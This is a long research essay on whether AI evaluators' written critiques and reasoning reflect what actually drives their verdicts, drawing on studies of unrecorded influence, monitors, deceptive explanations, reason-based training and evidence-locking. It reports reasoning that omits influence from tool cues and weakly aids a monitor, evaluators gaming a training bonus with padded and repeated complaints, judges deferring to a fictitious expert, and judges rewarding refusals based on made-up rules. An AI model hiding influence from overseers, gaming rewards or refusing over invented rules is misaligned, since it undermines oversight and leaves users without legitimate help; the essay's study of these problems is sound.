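Suppose half of a model's answers follow the user's preference and the reasoning records the decision to do so in 40% of those. The influence then goes unrecorded in 30% of all its answers. Across the models, between 43% and 58% of answers followed the preference, depending on how the cue arrived. For all 15 models, the reasoning recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when the model had to infer the preference than when a summary stated it. Unrecorded influence was 3 to 21 percentage points more common with tool output. Each of the 11 models tested on reading the cues identified the preferred side more than 80% of the time, so inability to read them doesn't seem to be the cause.

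The exact rates depend on which language model reads the reasoning. Gema and colleagues used one model to decide whether each piece of reasoning recorded the decision. A second model found such records more often for all 15, although its results showed the same main differences.

They also tested whether reading the reasoning helps to detect the influence. A monitoring model rated how much each answer seemed tailored to the user's preference. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the monitor scored 0.71 to 0.73 when it saw both the reasoning and the answer. When the cue was in the user's message, this was only 0.01 to 0.02 higher than its score without the reasoning. When the cue came from a tool, the reasoning did not reliably improve its score. A weaker monitor gained a little from the reasoning in every condition but was less accurate overall.

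Asking for more reasoning doesn't consistently increase disclosure. Moving GPT-OSS-120B from medium to high reasoning effort cut unrecorded influence by 5 to 12 percentage points, but longer reasoning made no clear difference for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

These results don't carry over directly to evaluators, because adapting an answer to the user can be part of an assistant's job, while a grader is supposed to ignore people's preferences. But evaluators of agents' work get much of their information from tools and files, where an earlier reviewer's opinion may well appear. Brown and colleagues found that a note in the agent's log affected Sonnet roughly half as much as one in its instructions. If judges are like the assistants in the other experiment, they would also be less likely to record the influence of a note in the log.

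A model can often reach a good verdict without writing any reasons, as Jayarao and colleagues' judges did on ordinary chats, so a written critique may not record how the model reached its verdict. If a label affects the verdict, it may do so before the model starts writing the critique. The model can then write a sound comparison of the two responses without mentioning the label.

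## What written reasons do to the people and models who read them

Someone who reads only the critique can't see that a label or an expert's note changed the verdict. They can still accept the verdict or reject it, and useful critiques would lead readers to accept more right verdicts without accepting as many more wrong ones. One can measure this with what may be called the acceptance gap:

G = P(accept | right verdict) − P(accept | wrong verdict)

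The gap is 0 for a reader who accepts every verdict, however accurate the evaluator is, and 1, or 100 percentage points, for a reader who accepts every right verdict and no wrong ones.

Suppose an evaluator gives 1,000 verdicts without critiques and 1,000 with them, and that writing critiques makes it slightly more accurate.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 800 | 820 |
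| Right verdicts that readers accept | 680 (85%) | 763 (93%) |
| Wrong verdicts | 200 | 180 |
| Wrong verdicts that readers accept | 100 (50%) | 126 (70%) |
| Acceptance gap | 35 points | 23 points |

With critiques, the evaluator makes 20 fewer errors, but readers accept 26 more wrong verdicts. If readers stayed this trusting, the evaluator would need almost 86% accuracy to bring the number of accepted wrong verdicts back down to 100.

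But a smaller gap doesn't always mean worse decisions, because most of these verdicts are right. Readers wrongly reject 120 right verdicts without critiques and only 57 with them. Their total mistakes, including wrong acceptances, fall from 220 to 183. The critiques do more harm than good only if wrongly accepting a verdict is more than about 2.4 times as harmful as wrongly rejecting one, which could easily be true when the verdict is that a dose is safe.

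### People reading an AI's reasons

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, measured how much an AI's wrong verdicts shift people's beliefs with and without reasons. In the study, 589 Americans rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled each headline true or false, sometimes wrongly, and participants could revise their ratings. Some participants saw only this label, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

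A wrong label by itself raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, or more than 40% each.

The researchers got the explanations by giving GPT-3 a headline and having it complete "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". A verdict-first evaluator similarly has to find reasons for a verdict it has already given. But the researchers filtered the explanations for quality, and an evaluator's reasons for its own mistakes may be less persuasive than the explanations that were kept. Current models write far better than GPT-3, though.

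False explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional. The limits of the rating scale may also explain the difference, because someone who has already given a true headline a 4 can move up only one point if the AI agrees, but can move down three if it disagrees.

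People who did well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were no less affected by the false explanations. People who trusted AI more were more easily misled by wrong labels, but the explanations did not strengthen this effect more for them than for others. Explanations had less influence when they did not logically support the label.

Reasons have helped readers in other studies. In the LSAT experiment from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, explanations raised the acceptance gap from −10 points to about 37, if failing to recover from an incorrect prediction counts as accepting it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the models sometimes made up problems.

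The difference may come from what readers could check. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, and a reader can compare a summary with its source. Checking a headline about vaccines requires outside facts. Readers without those facts could judge only whether an explanation was coherent, and they did give less weight to explanations that weren't. By the same reasoning, a critique of the train answers should help readers. A critique that calls a dosing instruction "standard clinical practice" is riskier, because most readers can't check that claim. No experiment described here varied only checkability, so this explanation is tentative.

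### Readers who already have a view

Lawyers expect a court's written reasons to make its rulings easier to accept, and several experiments have tested this on the public. In *Lay Judgments of Judicial Decision Making*, Simon and Scurich (2011) gave 700 people three court decisions, each with one of four types of reasoning, and asked them to assess how the judges had reached the decisions, regardless of the outcome. Participants had trouble doing this. According to Robinson and Evans (2025), in *Does Procedural Fairness Impact Public Perception of Judicial Opinions?*, participants found the decisions they disagreed with unacceptable.

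Robinson and Evans ran two experiments on disputes that divide Americans. Participants watched a video of police running a driver off the road or of an anti-abortion protest outside a clinic, then read part of an invented court opinion. The researchers varied which side won and whether the opinion weighed both sides' interests evenly or gave one-sided, conclusory reasons.

Even-handed reasoning made the judge seem somewhat fairer, but agreeing with the outcome had four times as much effect in the police case and ten times as much in the protest case. Agreeing with the outcome also increased people's support for courts in general, while even-handed reasoning had no effect on it.

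Bonneau et al. found no loss of support for courts that admitted to reasons unrelated to the law. There was some evidence that even purely legal reasoning could lower support among people who disagreed with the outcome. In these experiments, a considerate opinion did little to win over people who wanted the other side to win, though Wald had worried about how dismissive rulings seem to the losing side.

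Researchers have also used the US Supreme Court's emergency orders, often called its shadow docket, to study what happens when a court gives no reasons. Davis and Benesh (2023), in *Procedural Justice and the Shadow Docket*, described the same immigration or death penalty ruling in two ways. In one version, the Court heard argument and published a signed opinion. In the other, it ruled in the middle of the night without argument, reasons or a count of the votes. The emergency version barely affected participants' basic support for the Court as an institution, but it did affect their approval of how the Court was doing its job, depending on whether they liked the policy. Smart, in *A Shadow's Influence?*, also found in a survey experiment that use of the shadow docket led to less support.

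Neither comparison isolates the effect of the missing reasons, because the Court in the emergency version also skipped oral argument and acted in haste, and either could have put people off.

None of these experiments can measure an acceptance gap either, because the disputes have no agreed right answer. They suggest that written reasons have little effect on readers who care who wins. Danry and colleagues' participants rated headlines that most of them must have known little about, and a few sentences from GPT-3 changed their ratings considerably. Someone checking an AI evaluator's verdict on an unfamiliar coding task is probably more like those participants than like a voter reading about abortion, though an annotator who has already chosen a favourite response may be more like the voter.

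### Models reading another model's reasoning

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten language models judge the same answers with and without the reasoning that had led to them. The judges gave their verdicts immediately and wrote no critiques. Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, and only 23% of its answers to 500 simple factual questions were right.

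In one example, Qwen3-8B had to identify the girl in the video for Green Day's "21 Guns". Its reasoning placed the song on the wrong album, mentioned a fan called Amanda Kessel and gave her name as the answer. The answer was wrong, but the reasoning was coherent enough to mislead weak judges.

The table shows acceptance rates calculated from the results for five judges on the factual questions. Each cell gives the rate without the reasoning, then the rate with it. The gaps are calculated from unrounded rates.

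| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance gap (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% | 35 → 10 | 58% → 33% |
| Llama3-70B | 94% → 94% | 58% → 74% | 36 → 19 | 54% → 41% |
| GPT-4o | 89% → 83% | 30% → 29% | 58 → 54 | 74% → 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% | 46 → 52 | 63% → 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | 62 → 48 | 76% → 84% |

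Qwen3-8B accepted right and wrong answers at about the same rates as the readers in the invented example when it didn't see the reasoning, but accepted nearly every answer when it did. Of the five models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 became better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the reasoning.

Claude's results show why accuracy alone can mislead. Reading the reasoning raised its accuracy by eight points, even though the gap between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers shrank. Claude accepted both kinds less often, which raised its accuracy because most of the answers were wrong. If 80% of the answers had been right and Claude's acceptance rates for each kind had been the same, reading the reasoning would have cut its accuracy from 87% to 63%.

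The opposite happened on easy school mathematics, where 94% of the answers were right. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 75% to 95% when it saw the reasoning, but only because it now accepted 99% of the answers. It accepted 87% of the wrong ones, up from 40%. (Only about 30 answers were wrong, so those two figures are rough.)

The stronger judges' suspicion also depended on where the reasoning came from. When DeepSeek-V3.1 supplied the answers, seeing its reasoning made every judge accept more of them. Tu and colleagues think its reasoning looked plausible and well organised even when the answer was wrong.

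To see what the judges were responding to, the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant sentences at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24% to 1%, although 45% of the answers in this test were right. When the same sentences came at the end, GPT-4o's rate fell only to 39%, but DeepSeek's still fell to 2%. Replacing the true sentences with false ones, such as one saying the orbit takes 100 days, had no consistent further effect.

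A few stray sentences about planets made DeepSeek, a strong judge, reject almost all of these correct answers, even though they were exactly as good as before. Some extra suspicion is reasonable, since a model that starts rambling about planets may well be less reliable. Weak judges had made the opposite error, accepting wrong answers because the reasoning was fluent.

### Checking a critic or taking its word

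In those experiments, all the reasons came from the model that had given the answer. Elasky and colleagues tested the effect of adding a critic. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. The same model, acting as critic, wrote whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker model, the judge, then labelled the solution right or wrong. For comparison, the judge also read the proposer's argument for its solution without a critique.

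The critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, though one of those gains shrank to 7 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. In all three pairings, the judge accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, without rejecting right ones much more often. The acceptance gap therefore widened, whereas it narrowed for weak judges when only the answering model supplied reasons.

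In the other two pairings, the critic made no clear difference. To look for an explanation, Elasky and colleagues took cases where the verdict was correct and scored whether the judge's written response showed that it had worked anything out for itself. With a critic present, the judges in the three successful pairings did so at least 91% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B did so 67–82% of the time with only a proposer, but 16–31% of the time with a critic as well. The rate for Qwen3-4B fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. These two judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion as if it were testimony, without checking it.

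Those two judges may also have had less to gain from their critics, which were no better than they were at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The critics' similar accuracy may also explain why deferring to them did no harm, whereas a judge that defers to a worse critic would lose accuracy. With only five pairings, and weak critics and passive judges appearing together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

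It is also unclear how much the successful judges' checks helped. Their final scores were within three points of the critic's. A judge that copied the critic would match its score, while one that tested each claim should catch some of the critic's mistakes and might score higher. The judges did write out checks, but a written check, like any other reason, can be a rationalization.

A single critique provided almost all the benefit. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rounds of argument, the judges in the three successful pairings gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. On the programming problems, adding a second adviser that argued for its own solution didn't close the gap with debate. More argument for an answer evidently didn't replace an independent opinion about whether it was right.

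### How good the reasons are

Readers would be right to accept critiques if the critiques were nearly always sound. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three professional data scientists audited 1,131 critiques of work by AI agents that dealt with retail customers or wrote data analysis code. AI judges had written a critique of each step an agent took and then said whether the step contained an error. The auditors considered only the steps that a judge had flagged.

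| Judge | Critiques | Real error, sound reasons | Real error, poor reasons | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| All | 1,131 | 49% | 26% | 25% |

An engineer who trusted these critiques would waste time on a nonexistent error in about a quarter of cases. In another quarter, the error would be real but the explanation could mislead the engineer about its cause. Scoring only the verdicts would miss this second problem. The judges flagged 844 real errors, and a third of those critiques gave poor reasons, slightly above the rate Wang and colleagues reported for leading models comparing two responses.

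More reasoning before the critique helped GPT-OSS-120B, mainly by cutting false alarms. Qwen3-235B had the highest share of sound critiques but flagged far fewer steps. It produced 148 sound critiques, compared with 250 from GPT-OSS-120B at high effort on the same agents' work. The audit doesn't count errors that every judge missed, so it can't show how much a reader would overlook by relying on the critiques.

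The three auditors agreed well on the 15 runs they all labelled, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they read each critique while deciding whether the step was wrong, and nobody looked for errors without seeing the critiques. If written reasons persuade experts as they persuade other people, the auditors may have accepted some bad critiques, and the true share of sound ones could be lower than 49%. It could also be higher. The auditors could see what the agent did next, which the judges could not, so hindsight may have made some reasonable objections look mistaken.

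Pisupati and colleagues report that reviewing one run took an average of 20 minutes for customer service and 30 for coding. Someone who skims the critique and accepts the verdict without reviewing the run has no such chance to catch the 287 false alarms.

### Finding the step that mattered

A sound critique can still mislead readers about which of its reasons affected the verdict. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether model readers can pick out the steps that mattered in solutions to mathematics problems. They measured a step's importance by its advantage:

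A(s, a) = P(y | s, a) − P(y | s)

Here y is the model's original final answer, s is the text up to that point, and a is the next step. To estimate each probability, the researchers stopped the model at that point, had it finish the solution 50 times, and counted how often it reached the same answer. They considered a step to matter if they were at least 95% sure it had changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points.

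In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. The first remark did not change the probability of the final answer and the second raised it from about 52% to 94%, although the two sound equally important.

Model readers were poor at finding such steps. When asked to rank the steps of each solution by importance, the best reader without special training scored about a ninth of what the noise in the measurements allowed. Training readers on the measured advantages helped, but mostly when the solution ended in a wrong answer. Among the 0.5% of steps that the better trained readers ranked highest, 55% to 60% had mattered in wrong solutions. In right solutions, 8% to 16% had mattered, compared with about 2% for steps picked at random. Du and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes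 may be easier to recognise than the steps that lead to a right answer. In wrong solutions, the step that mattered was also often the one where the model stated its answer, which is easy to spot.

Sometimes a model's response contained no important step. The researchers gave a small Qwen3 model 100 descriptions of personal disputes and asked it whether the writer of each was in the wrong. Without a hint about the answer, 58% of its responses contained at least one important step. With a hint, the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time, and only 15% of its responses contained an important step.

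These experiments used models as readers, and the texts were solutions and opinions, not critiques. People reading an evaluator's critique might do better, although they would be working from the same kind of text. A low advantage also doesn't mean that a step was unnecessary. If a judge works out on every run that 14:40 plus 95 minutes is 16:15, writing the sum has an advantage of about zero because the judge was always going to write it, even though the verdict may depend on it.

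## Making the verdict depend on good reasons

Developers have tried two ways of tying an evaluator's verdict to its reasons. They can reward the evaluator in training for giving the right reasons, or they can structure each evaluation so that the evaluator must base its score on evidence it has already written down.

### Counting the reasons a critique shares with people

Training on verdicts alone rewards any critique that reaches the right verdict. Rewarding a critique's contents requires something to compare them with. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, used reasons written by human experts from HelpSteer3, a collection of comparisons covering conversation, code, science and several languages. The paper's measure, rationale consistency, is the share of the experts' specific reasons that the evaluator's critique also contains.

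GPT-5 first split the experts' comments into single points. It kept concrete faults, merged duplicates, and dropped vague remarks and points on which the experts contradicted each other. The researchers kept 1,000 comparisons with three to seven points each. The evaluator then listed its own reasons, usually five, in order of importance before giving its verdict. Another model scored how fully each reason covered each of the experts' points, from 0 to 1, with a vague mention scoring 0.

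Each human point can pair with only one of the evaluator's reasons, and each reason with only one point. Otherwise a single sweeping complaint could earn credit for several points at once. If S_k is the highest total score that any such pairing gives for comparison k, and H_k is the number of human points, then over N comparisons

RC = (1/N) × Σ_k (S_k / H_k)

In one comparison, a user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips, with the message that playing in advance relieves stress. The experts preferred Response B. They noted that Response A never named the product, used hashtags and went over the limit, and that Response B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. o3 made three of these four points, so it scored 75%. o3-mini made none of them and scored 0%. It praised B's emojis and clear labels and, relying on B's heading,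 credited B with keeping to the limit.

The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4, where a low score means that a model's reasons differ from the experts'. o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3, although the two were about equally accurate. The paper calls this "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model that hides its real goals from its developers, but a low score doesn't show that a model is hiding anything.

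A score of 0.4 is hard to judge because the paper doesn't report how well one expert's reasons match another's. The list of points could combine comments from three people, so perhaps no single expert would have scored much higher. The list also contains only faults, so an evaluator gets no credit for correctly saying what a response did well. An evaluator limited to five reasons also can't fully match a list of seven.

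The ranking of the evaluators is more reliable than their scores. Two matching models gave nearly identical scores, and the evaluators ranked in a similar order on creative writing annotated by other people (a rank correlation of 0.85).

### Rewarding reasons and verdict together

Wang, Liu and colleagues then used the experts' points to train evaluators with GRPO. They multiplied two rewards:

R = R_verdict × R_reasons

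R_verdict is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and a wrong verdict makes the whole reward zero regardless of R_reasons. R_reasons is higher when the critique matches more of the human points and when the matching reasons come earlier in its list. At each matching reason, the program calculates the fraction of reasons up to and including that one that match. It then adds these fractions and divides the sum by the number of human points. Suppose there are four human points and the evaluator matches two of them. If the matches are its first and third reasons, R_reasons is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If they are its fourth and fifth, it is (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or 0.16.

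The table shows what happened to the reasons.

| | Before training | Trained on verdicts only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reasons that praise one response without comparing | 18% | 62% | 0.05% |

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. The evaluators checked less and wrote more sentences such as "Response B is more detailed". They earned almost the same reward for verdicts throughout training as evaluators trained with the combined reward, so a developer who tracked only that number would have missed the decline. Most of the improvement from the combined reward was on the kind of comparison used in training, and the evaluators barely improved on creative writing.

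Accuracy also improved. The larger evaluator, with 30 billion parameters, scored 87.1% on RM-Bench, which tests whether evaluators notice subtle errors regardless of style, and 82.0% on JudgeBench. The paper reports gains of 3 and 7 points over training on verdicts alone, but its detailed results show 2.2 and 6.3 points for this evaluator, and 3.1 and 9.1 for a smaller one with 14 billion parameters. JudgeBench's labels record objective correctness, so the evaluators hadn't merely learned to match human preferences.

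The experts' points also contain far more information than a label, which could explain the gain. An evaluator that has learned to count characters might count them just as well in a private draft. The experiment therefore supports training on reasons more strongly than it supports showing them.

The researchers also tried rewarding only the reasons, but the evaluators then gave verdicts that were inconsistent with their own reasoning. Without a reward for the verdict, nothing in the training connected the two.

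### Stretching a small supply of human critiques

Because human critiques are scarce, two other groups have tried to make a small number go further.

The reward in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* is less strict than the product above, because every right verdict earns 1 regardless of the critique. Wang, Wang and colleagues added a bonus if the critique's main arguments overlapped enough with those in a human critique. For comparisons without a human critique, they trained a second model to predict the bonus. They had to keep updating this model because its predictions became less accurate as the evaluator's critiques changed during training. Giving the bonus only where a human critique existed did worse than giving no bonus.

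The bonus raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter evaluator on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper reports 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) The critiques also became more useful to another model, which revised answers to programming problems using only the critiques. 87% of its revisions were correct, compared with 82% when it used critiques from an evaluator trained on verdicts alone. With the bonus, each training step took 26% longer for the 7-billion-parameter evaluator and 17% longer for one with 32 billion parameters.

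The evaluators also learned to exploit the bonus. When the bonus depended only on how many of the humans' points a critique covered, they wrote far too many complaints. The researchers changed the formula to penalise irrelevant complaints, but after longer training the evaluators began repeating the same one, so the researchers told the matching model to check for repetition.

EnGRICH goes further in using the content of human critiques. Li and colleagues had 12,000 comparisons with human critiques and 48,000 with labels only. They trained one helper model to write a list of key points that a good critique of a given comparison should make. A second helper marks each key point as matched, missing or incorrect in the evaluator's critique. If m points match, u are missing and e are incorrect, the critique scores

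q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that matches three of five points, misses one and misstates one scores 6/9, or 0.67. If it had left out the misstated point, it would have scored 6/8, or 0.75. A false statement therefore lowers the score more than an omission does, which makes sense when a false statement can lead to a wrong verdict.

GRPO learns nothing from a comparison if every sampled critique ends in the wrong verdict. In that case, EnGRICH shows the evaluator which key points it missed and has it try again, without revealing the right verdict. This is better than asking the evaluator to defend a verdict it has been given, although a list made up mostly of Response A's faults strongly hints at the right one.

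Li and colleagues compared EnGRICH with their own reruns of the other two methods. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Combined reward of Wang, Liu and colleagues | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| Bonus of Wang, Wang and colleagues | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

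Neither of the earlier methods clearly beat training on verdicts alone. The combined reward almost matched it, which is respectable given that it could use only the 12,000 comparisons with human critiques, a fifth of the 60,000 used to train the verdict-only evaluator. The bonus method didn't have this limitation, but its result may be understated because researchers rarely tune a competing method as carefully as their own.

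EnGRICH's gain depends on more than human critiques. In one test, Li and colleagues stopped training the helper that writes key points after it had learned from the human critiques. The Gemma evaluator then averaged 66.7%, slightly below training on verdicts alone. To produce the gain, the helper had to keep learning, mostly from comparisons that had only labels. There, it was rewarded for key points that gave higher scores to critiques with right verdicts than to critiques with wrong ones. So in EnGRICH, a good reason is partly just one that tends to accompany the right label.

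### What a match with human reasons can show

All three methods treat the experts' reasons as the standard, but people rationalize too. The federal judges in Spamann and Klöhn's first experiment were swayed by the defendant's traits but never mentioned them. An annotator might prefer one of two condolence letters because it is longer, but write that it shows more empathy. An evaluator trained on her choices and reasons would earn the full reward for picking long letters and calling them empathetic. Its rationale consistency would rise, but readers would understand less about what drove its verdicts.

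Reasons written by a model can be rationalizations by design. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, needed reference reasons for two sets of comparisons that had only labels, so they told Gemini 3 Pro which response had won and had it explain why. Gemini 3 Pro also judged whether evaluators' reasons, including its own, matched the ones it had written, which gave it an obvious advantage. It found wrong reasons behind only 2% to 6% of its own correct verdicts, compared with 10% to 21% of those from the chat version of GPT-5.

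But a reason can be worth learning even if it didn't influence the verdict of the person who wrote it. An evaluator that learns to count characters can tell whether any advertisement exceeds a 100-character limit, whatever led the person to mention length. Splitting human comments into concrete points helps because it removes many of the vague remarks that could justify any choice. The objection is stronger for the condolence letters, because nobody can check "more empathy" by counting.

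Lai and colleagues also have evidence that reasons matter when accuracy is nearly equal. They compared two evaluators whose accuracy differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, where the reference reasons came from people, one gave the wrong reasons for 59% of its right verdicts and the other for 40%. The researchers then used each evaluator to train a copy of the same chatbot. Both copies earned steadily more reward, but the one trained by the evaluator with better reasons kept improving on independent tests, while the other's results collapsed. The evaluators also differed in size and training, so a single pair can't show that the reasons made the difference, but it does show that benchmark accuracy didn't capture an important difference between them.

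Rewarding an evaluator for both its reasons and its verdicts can improve the reasons without making the verdicts more accurate. Lai and colleagues trained an evaluator with a reward it received only if both were right. On one set of human preferences, the share of right verdicts with wrong reasons fell from 46% to 27%, compared with training on verdicts alone, but accuracy was 65.7% either way. On RewardBench 2, accuracy rose from 88.1% to 92.0%.

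None of these rewards requires the verdict to depend on the reasons. An evaluator could choose a verdict because of a label, write the reasons an expert would give for it, and receive the full reward. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a version of this problem in evaluators that compare responses on one criterion at a time, which may choose response A overall and then favor it on every criterion. The paper uses a separate model to judge each criterion alone and rewards the evaluator for agreeing with it. *Judging the Justification* (2026) scores whether a critique is sound, covers what matters and supports the verdict, without using reference reasons.

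Both methods make it harder to earn a reward with an empty critique. But a critique can be sound and support the verdict without having influenced it.

### Locking the evidence before the score

The alternative is to leave the model as it is and restrict what it may use when it scores. Tapwal and colleagues, who tested how labels sway judges of summaries, call their version Proof-Before-Preference. It has three steps:

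1. The judge writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary. It quotes or points to the passage that supports each note, and gives no verdict.
2. The notes are now locked, so the judge may not edit them or add evidence. Using only the notes, it scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
3. It combines the scores, normally with equal weights, and gives a verdict with a one-sentence justification that refers to the notes.

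In the train example, the notes would record that Response A gives 16:05 and that the correct time is 16:15. The judge would then have to give A a low score for accuracy. A's friendly reminder could still earn points, but only under another criterion.

To test the lock, the researchers showed five small judges false labels, recorded their verdicts, and then revealed what they called the true labels. The judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts with the ordinary prompt or a list of criteria, but only 5% to 22% with locked notes. With locked notes, they also declared far more ties, in about 89% of verdicts whether or not they saw labels. With the criteria prompt, showing them labels had eliminated most ties.

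The high rates without a lock may reflect a response to correction more than to the labels themselves. With the ordinary prompt, Mistral-7B always chose Summary 1, whether the labels were false or true. Yet it changed 76% of its verdicts when the researchers replaced false labels with true ones partway through. The correction of the earlier labels seems to have prompted the changes, much as a person might take a correction as a hint to change their answer.

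Ties may also make the lock look better than it is. A tie was usually correct for these pairs, and a judge that always declared one would never have changed its verdict. The researchers acknowledge that the lock makes judges abstain more on close pairs. They didn't compare the three prompts on pairs with a clear winner, where too many ties would lower accuracy.

The rule resembles the one in *Chenery*, under which a court holds an agency to the grounds it gave. But the court is separate from the agency, while the lock in Tapwal and colleagues' published prompt is only an instruction to the judge, which can still see the summaries and their labels while it scores. A developer could enforce the lock by sending only the notes to a new model call and having a program add up the scores. Even then, the labels might have influenced the notes, just as an agency can write grounds to suit the result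 it wants. Hiding the labels from the start would be simpler, if the developer knows which information is irrelevant.

An enforced lock would also make the judge more vulnerable to its own mistakes. Suppose the notes on the painkiller reply wrongly say that it never mentions food. A judge that can still read the reply might notice the words about the evening meal and pass it anyway, but a judge that sees only the notes can't catch the error. Because locking makes the verdict depend on the reasons, it increases anchoring on the critique. It suits judges that take accurate notes but are swayed by labels, and it could do harm with judges that misread the reply. Requiring a quotation for each note should catch some invented claims, but it won't reveal what the judge overlooked.

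### Safeguards against a false note

Unlike a small judge that misreads the evidence, a larger judge can gather the right evidence and then defer to someone else's opinion. After finding that Claude Sonnet 4.6 often did this with a fictitious expert, Brown and colleagues tried four safeguards. The first was a line in the prompt warning that any earlier review might be unreliable and telling the judge to reach its own conclusion. The second was a checklist that required the judge to list the task's requirements, cite something it had observed for each, and pass the work only if every requirement had support. The third was a page of advice drawn from the judge's past runs. The fourth was a second pass that overturned any failing verdict that didn't cite a specific failure.

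The expert's note always contradicted the judge's first verdict, so it sometimes corrected a mistake. The last column of the table is calculated from the two rates, assuming a judge that gets 75 of 100 verdicts right without a note.

| Safeguard | Right verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | 69 |
| Warning | 5% | 12% | 74 |
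| Evidence checklist | 16% | 19% | 68 |
| Advice from past runs | 8% | 13% | 72 |
| Second pass | 16% | 29% | 70 |

(The 18% is higher than Sonnet's 11% in the main experiment, possibly because it averages the rates for the five sets of tasks.)

The warning worked best and cost almost nothing, but it also removed more than half of the helpful corrections. It saves 13 of every 100 right verdicts but prevents the correction of 18 of every 100 wrong ones. It therefore helps only if notes that contradict the judge are wrong more than about 58% of the time. In the calculation above, they are wrong 75% of the time. A company whose reviewers are usually right when they disagree with the judge would do better without the warning.

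Not all the lost corrections were worth keeping. Brown and colleagues estimate that only about a third came from better investigation, and that in many of the others the judge had deferred to a note that happened to be right. They wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it would probably work less well against a hint they hadn't anticipated.

The checklist is the closest of the four safeguards to evidence-locking, and it did worse than no safeguard. This may be because it is lopsided. The judge needs support for every requirement to pass the work, but needs to find only one requirement unsupported to agree with a note saying the work failed. A judge can easily write that some requirement is unsupported in almost any piece of work.

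### When reasons are worth their cost

Written reasons add to the cost of every verdict but improve accuracy only when they correct a wrong one. In Jayarao and colleagues' tests, thinking before the verdict prevented 19 errors per 100 comparisons in mathematics and code but only one per 100 in ordinary chat. If thinking adds one cent to the cost of each verdict, it saves money on mathematics and code when an error costs more than about five cents, and on ordinary chat only when an error costs more than a dollar.

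Spending money on detailed criteria, which someone has to write only once, is often more effective than paying for a critique of every verdict. For matters of taste, averaging several quick scores is a reasonable default. A critique may still be useful if people want to know which taste the evaluator is applying.

How people will use the verdicts matters as much as the task. A benchmark that ranks models needs accurate verdicts, but hardly anyone reads the reasons for each one. The judge can therefore reason in a private draft, and the developer can keep a sample of critiques for people to audit.

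An evaluator is worth more money and time when it will be used to train another model, because its mistakes carry over into that model. A developer about to use hundreds of thousands of verdicts has good reason to pay for some human critiques and accept slower training of the evaluator. People should also read what the trained model writes, because long reasoning did not stop judges from rewarding refusals based on made-up rules.

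When a person will act on a single verdict, a critique is worthwhile if checking it is quicker than redoing the review. An engineer told that line 40 divides by zero can check that line. A critique of dosing advice should go to a pharmacist, who can check it before the patient sees the verdict.

Some decisions need reasons even if writing them doesn't make the verdicts more accurate. A student who fails an exam, or a claimant who is refused a benefit, can't challenge the decision without knowing the grounds for it. The institution should defend the decision on those grounds. If they turn out to be wrong, it should decide the case again instead of asking the model for better ones.
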